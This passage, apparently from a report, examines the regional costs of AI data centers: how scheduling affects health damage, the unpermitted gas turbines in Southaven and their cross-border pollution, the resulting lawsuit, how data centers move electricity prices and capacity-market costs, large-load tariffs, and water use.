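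The next table applies three rules to 300 MWh of work in the invented regions, assuming either region could take all of it. The last rule is based only on the worst-off region, not on the power bill.

| Rule | MWh in A | MWh in B | Power bill | Damage in A | Damage in B | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest power | 0 | 300 | $10,500 | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Lowest combined cost | 300 | 0 | $15,000 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
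| Lightest burden on the worst-off region | 225 | 75 | $13,875 | $4,500 | $4,500 | $9,000 |

Counting health damage cuts the total from $18,000 to $6,000, but all of the $6,000 falls on A. The minimax rule reduces the worst burden to $4,500 but adds $3,000 to the total. People in A and B could reasonably disagree about which rule is better.

### What moving the work could achieve

Li and colleagues simulated ten data centers in the United States, Europe and Asia. They used an 18-day record of computing demand from BLOOM, a large language model, and measured carbon emissions and water use rather than health damage. The figures below cover all 18 days, and the power bill is the average per data center.

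| Rule | Power bill | Carbon, average site | Carbon, worst site | Water, worst site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest power | $29,170 | 118 tons | 205 tons | 2,608 m³ |
| Lowest carbon | $47,708 | 91 tons | 167 tons | 2,672 m³ |
| Nearest data center | $47,038 | 112 tons | 143 tons | 2,091 m³ |
| Minimax, future unknown | $37,643 | 106 tons | 139 tons | 1,928 m³ |
| Minimax, future known | $36,106 | 103 tons | 129 tons | 1,705 m³ |

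Sending jobs where power was cheapest moved more work to Texas and produced more carbon at the worst site than any other rule in the table. Minimizing total carbon also left the worst site worse off than sending each job to the nearest data center. Compared with the cheapest schedule, the realistic version of the minimax rule cut carbon at the worst site by 32% and water use by 26%, but raised the power bill by 29%. Compared with using the nearest data center, it cut the bill by 20%, but reduced carbon at the worst site by only 3% and water use by 8%.

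The minimax rule works less well in practice than with perfect foresight because nobody knows a region's total burden until the period ends. Li and colleagues' software deals with this by keeping a running penalty for each data center. The penalty rises when carbon or water use exceeds its target, and the software then sends later jobs elsewhere. Forecasts can help, but Hajiesmaili and colleagues caution that a scheduler can't assume they are correct.

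A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues assign each burden to the place where the data center stands. They use carbon as a stand-in for local pollution on the grounds that coal plants produce both. Han and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the fairness study, later found a correlation of only 0.34 between carbon emissions and health damage per MWh across 14 US grid regions. A schedule that looks fair to ten host regions may therefore be unfair to the people downwind of the power plants.

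Han and colleagues tested their method's effect on health damage using the electricity use that Meta reported for 13 US sites in 2023. They calculated what would have happened if software had moved work between the sites. The results depend on how far each site could exceed its normal load. The table shows changes relative to the actual distribution of work across the sites.

| Extra capacity at each site | Health cost, cheapest power | Health cost, health-informed | Power bill, health-informed |
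|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −4.8% | −11.2% | −2.4% |
| 50% | +5.9% | −25.8% | −3.0% |
| 100% | −6.4% | −43.1% | −3.7% |

With 50% extra capacity, the cheapest schedule raised the health cost from $393 million to $416 million, while the health-informed one lowered it to $292 million. The health-informed schedule therefore prevented $124 million of damage compared with the cheapest one, for $19 million more in electricity. With 20% or 100% extra capacity, however, the cheapest schedule also lowered the health cost. Minimizing carbon emissions raised the health cost by about 3% to 4% in all three cases, so a company could meet a climate goal while making more people ill.

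The health damage from a single large job can depend heavily on where it runs. Han and colleagues estimated that training a model the size of Llama 3.1 would cause $0.23 million of health damage in Prineville, Oregon, and $2.5 million in Altoona, Iowa. Electricity is slightly cheaper in Altoona, so at the prices they list, a company would save about $180,000 by training there instead of in Prineville. It would also add almost $2.3 million of health damage, which is more than the whole electricity bill.

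### Limits on moving real work

The savings in these studies are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Han and colleagues let the software move all of a site's work, as long as the receiving site had room. Companies pay a lot for AI chips and try to keep them busy, so few are likely to keep 50% extra capacity, which would leave a third of the total idle. A site also needs a grid connection large enough for the additional load.

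Training is easier to move than answering users' requests, which is more urgent. A company can pause a training run and resume it later, or choose the site before it starts, and Hajiesmaili and colleagues suggest that a run might even change sites partway through. For users' requests, a company can sometimes use a smaller model that needs less energy. Li and colleagues also tested a version in which only some requests could cross between continents, and the results barely changed. However, each of their simulated data centers had only 1 MW of servers. Moving hundreds of megawatts of demand could bring different power plants into use and change the health damage per MWh that the software relied on.

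The software also needs good data on health damage, which varies with the weather and with which power plants are running. Han and colleagues used five-minute estimates from the data provider WattTime, but these cover only deaths from PM2.5. *Predicting Public Health Impacts of Electricity Usage* (2025) presents HealthPredictor, a machine-learning system that forecasts the health effects of electricity use so that customers can change when and where they use power. Better forecasts would remove a technical obstacle, but a company would still have little financial reason to use them.

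A company that wants to reduce the harm must still decide how to weigh total harm against harm to the worst-off region. Li and colleagues leave this choice to whoever operates the system. Their software could just as easily use weights set by a regulator or limits negotiated with the affected counties. Without either, people downwind have no say in the settings and probably can't tell when the work has moved.

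## How on-site gas turbines polluted across a state line

Some data centers generate electricity on site with gas turbines or diesel generators instead of drawing it from the grid. Because the exhaust comes from one known place, researchers can look for it directly instead of estimating which distant power plants increased their output. The best-documented example is in Southaven, Mississippi, where dozens of turbines power a data center just over the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. Mississippi officials let the turbines run without an air permit, but most people in the worst-affected area live in Tennessee.

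The data center, Colossus 2, belongs to Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), which SpaceX owns. Colossus 2 powers the company's chatbot, Grok. A subsidiary, MZX Tech, operates the turbines.

Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years, and a developer with its own turbines can start sooner. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gas-fired capacity in development to supply US data centers directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW. Nearly half of the proposed equipment is reciprocating engines or simple-cycle turbines. Unlike combined-cycle plants, these don't use their exhaust heat to make more electricity, and they emit more per MWh. Some of these turbines come on trailers, and companies can lease them.

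### How the turbines avoided a permit

SpaceXAI first used trailer-mounted turbines at an earlier data center in Memphis, Colossus 1. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit law firm, accused the company of running at least 35 turbines there without permits, according to IBTimes UK's *xAI's Colossus 2 AI Goes Gigawatt‑Scale*. In July 2025 the county health department issued a permit for 15 turbines. The permit limited nitrogen oxides to 2 parts per million and required selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes nitrogen oxides by mixing ammonia into the exhaust and passing it over a catalyst.

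Less than a month later, the company began installing turbines in Southaven, about 1.6 km south of the state line. Mississippi's environmental agency had told the company on July 29, 2025, that it did not need a permit for turbines that stayed on their trailers and left within 12 months. The state classes these turbines as "mobile sources", which are exempt from the permits that power plants need.

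The exemption applied to each turbine separately and did not limit how many the company could bring. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that the company started with 18 turbines in August 2025 and had 46 by May 2026, and that the agency said the company did not have to give notice when it added more. By July the state's list had 69, although one never arrived. The fleet could then generate about 1.8 GW, more than the largest nuclear reactor in the country.

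Each new turbine also had its own 12-month deadline. The last deadlines fall in July 2027, by which time the site will have had "temporary" turbines for nearly two years.

Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center argue that the exemption for portable engines is meant for much smaller machines, and that federal law treats a turbine as stationary even if mounted on a vehicle. One model used in Southaven is nearly 100 feet long when installed and weighs more than 200,000 pounds, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026).

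The EPA issued new standards for turbines in January 2026. TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center* reported that the standards put on-site turbines under the same Clean Air Act requirements as stationary power plants. But the standards also created a category for turbines that stay in one place no more than 24 months, which lets new gas-fired units emit up to 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides. One of the EPA's reasons was public commenters' argument that a system as complicated as selective catalytic reduction (SCR) would cancel out the speed that makes temporary turbines useful. Mississippi kept its own exemption.

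In March 2026, Mississippi's permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines for the same site, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The permit requires selective catalytic reduction (SCR) and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, but neither is required for the temporary turbines next to them.

The permanent turbines were late, and on July 30 the state and the company signed a settlement, the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order*. It bars new temporary turbines and sets a retirement date for each existing one. It also lets 13 of the 14 turbines with SCR stay past their 12 months, until the end of 2026, because they can meet the permanent plant's limits. Both sides agreed that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements". An amendment in September gave two other turbines until May 2027. The company had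 shut down 11 turbines by the end of August, according to *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility* (Bennett, 2026).

### The satellite evidence

Burning gas in a turbine produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. Satellites can measure the number of nitrogen dioxide molecules in the lower atmosphere above each square centimeter of ground, called a column. Qiang and colleagues used TEMPO, a satellite instrument that scans North America every hour during daylight.

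For each scan, they took the average column within 5 km of the turbines and subtracted the average for an area 10 to 20 km away. They weighted that reference area to resemble the land near the turbines in traffic, land use and earlier pollution. They then compared the difference, E, with its value on the same dates and at the same hours in the two previous years:

D = E₂₀₂₆ − ½(E₂₀₂₄ + E₂₀₂₅)

Subtracting the reference area removes pollution that affects the whole region, and matching the dates removes seasonal effects. From April to July 2026, D was 1.10 quadrillion molecules per square centimeter (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 1.66). This was a rise in nitrogen dioxide of about 49% over the average column near the turbines in the two previous years, which was 2.24 quadrillion. In August and September, D reached 2.69 quadrillion. Weaker winds explain about a third of that further rise.

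Qiang and colleagues used a second satellite instrument, TROPOMI, to compare Southaven with 655 other urban locations. They divided each location's change from its 2020–2025 average by the location's usual variation plus the error in the 2026 measurement. Southaven scored 4.63, and no other location scored above 1.82. The highest score anywhere in the previous six years was 2.68, near Green Bay, Wisconsin.

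An unusual increase could still have come from something other than the turbines, so the researchers tested other explanations.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two nearby power plants | How much they would have to emit to explain the increase | About 75 times their reported emissions |
| Construction | The same site before the turbines arrived, and a data center site in Richland Parish, Louisiana | No significant increase at either |
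| Regional weather or a fault in the data | 15 other cities in the same satellite scans | No significant increase from April to July |
| A change in wind direction | All three years' scans aligned with the winds of 2024 or 2025 instead of 2026 | Little or no increase downwind |

The increase also followed the pattern expected of pollution from the turbines. It grew with the fleet, by about 0.16 quadrillion molecules for every 100 MW of turbines without SCR. It was larger in light winds, which let exhaust build up, and it fell by half within about 4 km. Together, these results make another source unlikely. Removing the turbines without SCR will provide a further test, because the readings should then drop clearly.

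The satellite readings don't show how much nitrogen dioxide people breathed, because they include gas high above the ground. They also can't show whether the air exceeded the federal limit.

### Who lives in the hotspot

Qiang and colleagues defined the hotspot as the area where the column rose by at least 0.5 quadrillion molecules between April and September. About 116,000 people live there (range 103,000 to 138,000), and 65.5% of them are in Tennessee (range 52% to 76%). The researchers chose the cutoff, and a different one would change the count.

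| | Black (non-Hispanic) | Below the poverty line |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot | 76% | 27% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | 52% | 18% |
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | 33% | 10% |

On the Tennessee side, 93% of hotspot residents are Black. The turbines are in DeSoto County, which is whiter and less poor than the Memphis neighborhoods their exhaust reaches. Nationally, data centers are not concentrated in poorer places, but comparisons based on where the buildings stand would miss a case like this one.

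No regulatory monitor measures nitrogen dioxide inside the hotspot. The nearest two are 25 km away in Tennessee and 28 km away in Arkansas, and as of May the Tennessee monitor had reported no data for 2026. The only Mississippi monitor with data for 2026 was about 530 km away. The company does not publish hourly emissions, and the state's draft ozone plan for DeSoto County leaves the turbines out of its pollution estimates. Without the satellites, residents would have had little official data to show that the air had changed.

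### Where the deaths occur

Qiang and colleagues estimated the fleet's emissions by combining the operating hours that the company's consultant had reported to the state with emission rates for each turbine model. The result was about 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour, equivalent to about five times the permanent plant's annual limit. They then used an air quality model, InMAP, to estimate deaths from the fine particles that nitrogen oxides form.

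The turbines' pollution causes an estimated 4.4 deaths a year, a loss valued at about $49 million. Mississippi has 18.2% of the deaths, Tennessee 35.2%, and other states 46.6%. The particles take hours to form, so only half of the deaths occur within about 150 km. People in south Memphis breathe more nitrogen dioxide, but most of the estimated deaths are spread thinly over places too far away for the satellites to detect a change.

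The number of deaths depends heavily on the method.

| Method | Deaths a year | Share outside Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 4.4 | 82% |
| Exhaust released at ground level | 5.4 | 76% |
| AP4 model, exhaust released at ground level | 6.0 | 97% |
| Mortality function from a newer study of US adults | 8.5 | 82% |
| Mortality function for people 65 and older | 3.4 | – |
| EASIUR model | 1.5 | – |

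The newer study's function nearly doubles the estimate because it links the same rise in particles to about twice the increase in the death rate. These figures all exclude particles that the turbines emit directly, ozone, and the effects of nitrogen dioxide itself, such as childhood asthma. The true total could easily be several times higher or lower than 4.4. The finding that most deaths occur outside Mississippi is more reliable because it holds in every version that breaks the deaths down by state.

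Qiang and colleagues found that the turbine fleet and the region's power plants do about equal damage per MWh when nitrogen oxides, sulfur dioxide and directly emitted particles are all counted. The fleet's nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage per MWh as the power plants', but some of the grid's power comes from coal, which adds sulfur dioxide and particles. Switching to the grid might therefore have moved much of the harm from Memphis to people near coal plants. Putting SCR on every turbine would have made the on-site power cleaner than the grid's.

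### Why nobody required cleaner turbines

The turbines without selective catalytic reduction (SCR) produced 78% of the fleet's electricity and 98% of its nitrogen oxides. Adding SCR to them would prevent about 88% of the deaths. SCR was clearly practical, since seven of the first eight turbines to arrive had it. Whether adding it is worth the money depends on how many years of use and which people the calculation includes.

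Qiang and colleagues compared benefits and costs with a formula that, leaving out ammonia, comes to:

ratio = (B × L × A) ÷ (K + O × A)

B is the damage avoided each year, K is the cost of buying and installing the equipment, and O is the yearly cost of running it. L reduces the benefits slightly because some avoided deaths would have come years later. A is the number of years of use, with later years given less weight. At a discount rate of 7% a year, A is 0.93 for one year and 12.4 for 30 years.

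Thirty years of use therefore yields about 13 times the benefit of one year but costs only about one and a half times as much, because the owner buys the equipment once. The next table gives the benefit-to-cost ratios for SCR on new turbines. A ratio above 1 means the benefits exceed the cost. The Mississippi figures for one and two years are based on the state's 18.2% share of the damage.

| Years of use counted | Damage in all states | Damage in Mississippi only |
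|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.06 |
| 30 | 1.49–1.62 | 0.27–0.29 |

Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) prevents enough damage to justify its cost only if the calculation includes both the turbine's whole life and the people in other states. The avoided damage takes about nine or ten years to match the cost, much longer than any temporary stay. Adding SCR to a turbine already in Southaven is even harder to justify, since the damage avoided in its remaining time there would be worth less than 8% of the cost. If every state considers only the period when a turbine is within its borders, the turbine may never get SCR.

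This matters more because companies keep using the turbines for longer than a year. The firm that leases them to SpaceXAI spreads their cost over 25 years in its accounts, and its contract to power this data center runs for seven years. In South Australia, the government bought nine similar turbines for an emergency power plant in 2017. By 2022 they had moved to two other power stations, under 25-year leases.

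The 30-year result favors SCR by assuming that a turbine spends its whole life somewhere like Southaven, close to a large city. With the damage rates of a site in Carson County, Texas, the ratio falls to between 0.82 and 0.90, so SCR would not be worth its cost there. Some ammonia also escapes from the SCR equipment and forms particles, which lowers the Southaven ratio to between 1.20 and 1.47 at the levels the permanent plant's permit allows. The newer mortality function, on the other hand, raises the Southaven ratio to about 3. The case for SCR is good for turbines that will mostly run near cities, but weaker for those that may end up in sparsely populated areas.

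Qiang and colleagues recommend emission standards that still apply when equipment moves to a new site. The EPA may be moving in that direction, since it sent a proposed rule on movable turbines to the White House for review in October 2026. Running the cleanest turbines first would be cheaper and would cut deaths by 20% to 34% without new equipment. Mississippi's schedule does nearly the opposite, because it requires all the turbines with SCR to stop by December 31, 2026. The turbines still allowed to run in January will emit on average about 16% more nitrogen oxides per MWh than the fleet allowed in December.

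### The incentive to pollute near borders

Any government that pays for pollution controls but counts only the benefits to its own residents will require too few of them near its borders. Suppose a control costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of harm. If the plant is in the middle of the state and 80% of the harm would fall on residents, the state counts $12 million in benefits and requires the control. If the plant is at the border and only 20% would fall on residents, the state counts $3 million and doesn't require it. A company that wants to avoid the expense therefore has a reason to build near the border. Earlier research that Qiang and colleagues cite found that pollution is often concentrated near borders.

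The Southaven site is next to the data center it serves, which is enough to explain putting turbines there, and none of this proves that SpaceXAI chose it because the exhaust would blow into Tennessee. But the border gave the company a choice of regulators. Memphis had required SCR on all 15 turbines in its permit, while 54 of the 68 turbines that arrived in Southaven had no SCR.

Moving turbines away from borders would not solve the whole problem. About 70% of deaths from US power plant air pollution occur outside the state where the plant stands, so the share for Southaven is high but not extraordinary. The Clean Air Act requires states to curb pollution that keeps their neighbors from meeting air quality standards, and a downwind state can petition the EPA to enforce this. Delaware and Maryland waited about two years for a decision when they petitioned, and a trailer-mounted turbine can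 arrive, run for a year and leave in less time.

### The lawsuit and the company's response

The Clean Air Act also lets individuals and groups sue polluters directly, wherever they live. This matters in south Memphis, where residents cannot vote for the Mississippi officials who let the turbines run. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the 27 turbines then in Southaven. It asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). It also wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines and order the best available pollution controls, as Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* explains. (Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.)

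The company replied that the NAACP cannot sue on its members' behalf and that enforcing air standards is mainly the states' job. The Justice Department sided with the company. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports a supporting statement that the military had used Grok in attacks on Iran and that hindering the company would harm national security. The statement supports keeping the data center running but doesn't explain why the turbines need to run without SCR.

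On October 20, 2026, the judge rejected the government's request to dismiss the case, and on October 30 rejected the company's. The second ruling confirmed that the law gives the NAACP the right to sue, according to *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (Ireland, 2026). The case can now go ahead, but the rulings do not settle whether the company broke the law. If the NAACP wins, the state's agreement that the company broke no Mississippi rule may not protect it, because the claim is under federal law.

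Southaven residents have also filed a proposed class action over noise. xAI and SpaceX say several of the claims rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

In a July 30 statement, months before Qiang and colleagues published their findings, the company said it was "rapidly removing" the mobile turbines as permanent power became available. It also said it was investing in new emission controls for them and spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter equipment. When Mississippi Today asked the state agency why it had extended the deadlines, the agency would not elaborate on the text of the order. In late October, Musk announced two more data centers for the Southaven site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

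## How data centers change electricity bills and water supply in a region

A data center that buys power from the grid shares lines and power plants with everyone else in the region. If it needs new lines or plants, state regulators and grid operators decide who pays for them. The people who pay can live far from the data center. People in New Jersey, for example, may pay more for electricity because of data centers in Virginia that their own officials never voted on.

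### How a utility recovers its costs

A regulated utility can't set its own prices. Cappers (2026), in *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers*, a presentation to Montana legislators, explains how a state commission does it. The commission starts with the revenue the utility needs in a year:

R = O + D + rB + T

O is the cost of operations and maintenance, D is depreciation, B is the money invested in equipment and not yet recovered, r is the rate of return the commission allows, and T is taxes. The commission should count only prudent costs and equipment that serves customers. It then divides R among classes of customers, such as households and large industry, according to how much each class contributes to each cost. Finally, it sets the rates for each class.

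A utility with shareholders has a reason to welcome data centers, because it earns a return, the term rB, on whatever it builds for them.

Suppose a utility builds a $600 million power line for a data center and recovers $60 million a year from its customers. If the commission divides that cost by share of peak demand and households account for 60% of the peak, households pay $36 million a year, or $36 each if there are one million of them. If a contract instead charges the data center for the whole line, households pay nothing for it.

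The data center can also lower bills, because it helps pay for the grid that already exists. Suppose demand peaked at 10 GW before it arrived, with 6.6 GW coming from households, and the data center adds 1 GW. The households' share falls from 66% to 60%. If the existing grid costs $1 billion a year, each household saves $60, which more than covers the $36 it pays for the new line. If the grid costs only $400 million a year, each household saves $24 and ends up $12 worse off.

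### Higher prices in capacity markets

Some grid operators hold auctions to buy capacity, which is a promise to supply power in the future. The operator forecasts peak demand, normally three years ahead, and power plants offer to be available at a certain price. The most expensive offer needed to meet the forecast sets the price for every accepted offer, so a little extra demand can raise everyone's costs.

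In a hypothetical grid that needs 100,000 MW of capacity at $100 per MW per day, customers pay $10 million a day. If data centers add 5,000 MW and push the price to $150, the total rises to $15.75 million. The data centers pay $750,000 of that, the full market price for their share. Everyone else pays $15 million for the same capacity that used to cost $10 million.

PJM Interconnection, which runs the 13-state grid that includes Virginia and New Jersey, has had such increases. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data centers added to the cost of each auction. The trade publication Utility Dive reported the figures for July 2026 and for the last four auctions, and had earlier reported those for December 2025.

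| Auction | Total cost | Due to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| July 2026 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |
| Last four combined | $63.6 billion | $29.4 billion (46%) |

Each auction covers one year of supply, so the $29.4 billion comes to roughly $110 a year for each of the 65 million people on the grid. Businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay part of this.

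From January to July 2026, data centers added $10.48 per MWh to the wholesale price of power through the capacity market alone, or 9% of the total price, according to Utility Dive (2026). A household that uses 10 MWh a year would pay about $105 more if its supplier passed on the full amount.

Data centers are only one cause of PJM's high prices. The consultancy E3 attributed about half of the price increase between the 2024/25 and 2025/26 auctions to growing demand, and the rest to power plant retirements, changes in market rules and other limits on supply.

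In *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) found that obstacles outside the market keep companies from building power plants fast enough, even though high prices are supposed to attract new plants and eventually bring prices down. PJM expects its summer peak to grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW by 2030. The July auction reached its price ceiling of $325 per MW per day and still left the region about 6,800 MW short of its reserve target, according to Power Magazine's *PJM’s 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*. Customers will pay that price even though the grid will be less reliable than PJM wanted.

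### Equipment built for data centers that never open

A developer can finish a data center in two or three years, but the grid equipment to serve it can take three to eleven, according to Cappers. The utility therefore has to start building before the data center pays any bills. If the data center is smaller than planned, the utility commission must decide whether the developer, the utility's other customers or its shareholders pay for the unused equipment.

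Developers often ask for much more power than they will use. In Texas, requests to connect to the main grid total about 474 GW, more than five times the record peak demand, and data centers account for about 90% of them. Experts told Utility Dive (2026) that many of the requests may be speculative or duplicates. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, warns that utilities could overbuild if they plan for too many of these requests, or run short of power if they plan for too few.

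In a capacity market, customers can pay to meet forecast demand from data centers that are never built. The market monitor attributed $6.5 billion in PJM's December 2025 auction to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that did not exist yet.

### Whether bills have actually gone up

Studies of past bills disagree about whether data centers raise or lower electricity rates. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that growth in data center capacity between 2019 and 2024 reduced rates by 6% for the average residential customer, whose state's capacity grew 160%. *Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared utilities' prices with the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 and found that their arrival raised residential rates by 2.1% and average rates by 2.7%.

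A simple comparison of states could mislead because developers look for places with cheap power. Watten and colleagues tried to avoid this by using an instrumental variable, something that affects where data centers go but should not otherwise affect electricity prices. They chose the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan assigned to each state, after accounting for population and economic output. The link between highways and data centers is fairly weak. A statistical test designed for weak instruments still clearly rejected an increase in rates, but it can't rule out that highways affect electricity prices in some other way.

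Both studies' explanations fit the invented example. Watten and colleagues argue that new customers spread the fixed costs of the grid over more electricity, and that new power plants often cost less than the existing mix. Meeks and colleagues found smaller price increases where utilities made better use of their equipment. The increases were larger for investor-owned utilities (5.6% on average) and in states that have opened electricity supply to competition. A national average can therefore hide gains in one region and losses in another.

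Comparisons between nearby places can also miss a cost that those places share. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes that had data centers with others that previously had similar electricity bills. Bills differed by about $0.90 a month, which was not statistically significant. But neighboring ZIP codes usually belong to the same capacity market, so if data centers raised the price for both, the comparison would not show that increase. Comparisons between states that share a grid have a similar weakness.

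The timing of the two national studies matters more, because both end in 2024 and the first of PJM's four expensive auctions covered supply from June 2025. *AI for AI* (2026) points out that evidence from years of slow growth and spare capacity can't establish what happens once supply is tight. Watten and colleagues caution that supply limits could reverse their result. Even a study commissioned by the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, concluded that data centers had raised rates in PJM, though nowhere else, according to E&E News' *What AI data centers do — and don’t do — to electricity prices*.

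*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the Texas grid in 2030 with all 371 announced data center projects, which together would draw 38.9 GW. Texas has no capacity market, so scarcity raises the wholesale price of electricity directly. The table shows how much the data centers would add to residential electricity costs from May to October, assuming the same weather as in 2023.

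| Case | Wholesale price, cents per kWh | Transmission, cents per kWh | Total, cents per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 1.12 | 0.52 | 1.64 |
| Data centers pay no share of the new lines | 1.12 | 0.75 | 1.87 |
| New gas plants allowed beside data centers | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

In the main case, a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month would pay about $16 more a month. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents per kWh under the weather of other recent years. Many projects will never open, but even with only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase would be 0.67 cents per kWh, about 60% of its size at full demand.

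These modeled costs are not forecasts of bills. Zhou and colleagues left out winter, used an artificial version of the Texas transmission network and assumed that planners know future demand. Fixed-price contracts would also delay any increase. The more useful result is that most of the cost comes from the wholesale price, which data centers can raise even if they pay for every transmission line they need.

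In the last row of the table, allowing gas plants beside data centers cuts the added cost by 44%, mostly because the wholesale price rises less. In the model, developers add these plants at 44 of the 51 places where data centers connect to the grid. Ratepayers across Texas would save money, but people near those plants would breathe more exhaust.

### What a large-load tariff requires

Many states now use large-load tariffs, which are special prices and contract terms for very big customers, meant to keep their costs off other ratepayers. SEPA, an electric power association, had counted 104 approved or proposed tariffs and service rules in 37 states by June 30, 2026. Ohio's regulator approved one of the best-known, for the utility AEP Ohio, in July 2025. The terms below come from the law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, except for the ramp-up percentages,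 which come from Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.

| Clause | AEP Ohio's terms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | More than 25 MW of new demand | Exempts smaller customers |
| Land | Customer must own the site or have exclusive rights to it | Discourages duplicate requests |
| Study fee | About $10,000 to $100,000 | Makes the customer pay for the utility's planning |
| Cancellation | Customer repays all construction costs if it cancels, or delays by more than 12 months | Covers equipment built too early |
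| Ramp-up | Up to four years, with payments based on 50%, 65%, 80% and 90% of contracted demand | Gives the data center time to grow |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85% of contracted demand, compared with 65% before | Covers demand that never appears |
| Contract length | At least eight years after the ramp-up | Keeps the customer paying |
| Collateral | Required unless the company has strong credit ratings and ample cash | Covers bankruptcy |
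| Early exit | Three years of minimum charges, available only five years after the ramp-up | Covers early closure |
| Reassignment | Utility may try to transfer up to 25% of the capacity to another customer | Puts unused capacity to work |

Suppose a data center has a contract for 500 MW at a hypothetical price of $10 per kilowatt per month, but its demand reaches only 200 MW. It would pay $2 million a month if billed only for that demand, but $4.25 million if it had to pay for at least 85% of the contracted capacity. Leaving the contract early would cost it $153 million.

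Contracts can still end long before the equipment wears out. AEP Ohio's ramp-up and minimum term can cover 12 years. If a utility writes off the $600 million line evenly over 40 years, $420 million will remain at that point. Other ratepayers will have to pay it if the data center leaves and no new customer replaces it.

AEP Ohio's terms are fairly typical of recent tariffs, though details vary. In 55 tariffs reviewed by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, the average minimum contract was five years for those proposed before 2025 and 12 years for later ones (Utility Dive, 2026). A growing number include a "hold harmless" clause, which makes the customer pay any costs of serving it that the utility has not recovered. A few charge data centers more than the cost of service and use the extra money to help other customers.

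Large customers don't always accept these terms. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, opposed the Ohio tariff, while the state's consumer advocate supported it. In Wisconsin, Microsoft objects to proposed agreements for one of its data center campuses, arguing that they could charge large customers twice and still let costs reach households. The two utilities say their agreements protect other ratepayers. The state's utility commission considers them an improvement but not enough. The dispute is before FERC, which has told grid operators to address cost shifts in their rules for connecting large customers.

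A tariff can stop households from paying for a power line they don't need, but it doesn't lower the price of power or capacity that a market sets for everyone. To ease the pressure on those prices, a data center would have to bring new supply or use less power when supply is short. To encourage new supply, Pennsylvania's governor ordered faster permit reviews in August 2026 for data centers that use new power sources in their part of the grid and pay all the costs they cause.

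### Company pledges and the bill in Congress

In March 2026, seven large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers' demand for energy and infrastructure.

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's market monitor, says the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because data centers and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centers to arrange their own generation or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Other customers would then stop paying for data centers that might never open. The companies can't make this change through the pledge alone, because no single company controls the auction.

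In September 2026, the House of Representatives overwhelmingly passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make state regulators consider requiring data centers to cover the cost of their electricity (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, blocked the bill in the Senate on September 17 because he thought it did not go far enough (CBS News, *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*, 2026). He objected that it lacked enforcement, and his stricter alternative also met opposition (KPRC AM 950, *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs*, 2026).

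Heinrich had a point, because a regulator can consider a requirement and then reject it. The bill would still have pushed states without a large-load tariff to publicly debate one. But a state regulator can protect ratepayers only from costs it controls, and New Jersey's regulator, for example, can't change contracts in Virginia.

### Water at the data center and at the power plant

Data centers can also strain a region's water supply, though the figures people quote often measure different things. Some count water withdrawn, which is everything a facility takes from a river, an aquifer or the city's pipes, while others count water consumed, which is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Jordan Macknick and colleagues found in a 2012 review that a coal plant that runs river water through its cooling system once typically withdraws more than 36,000 gallons per MWh but consumes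 about 250.

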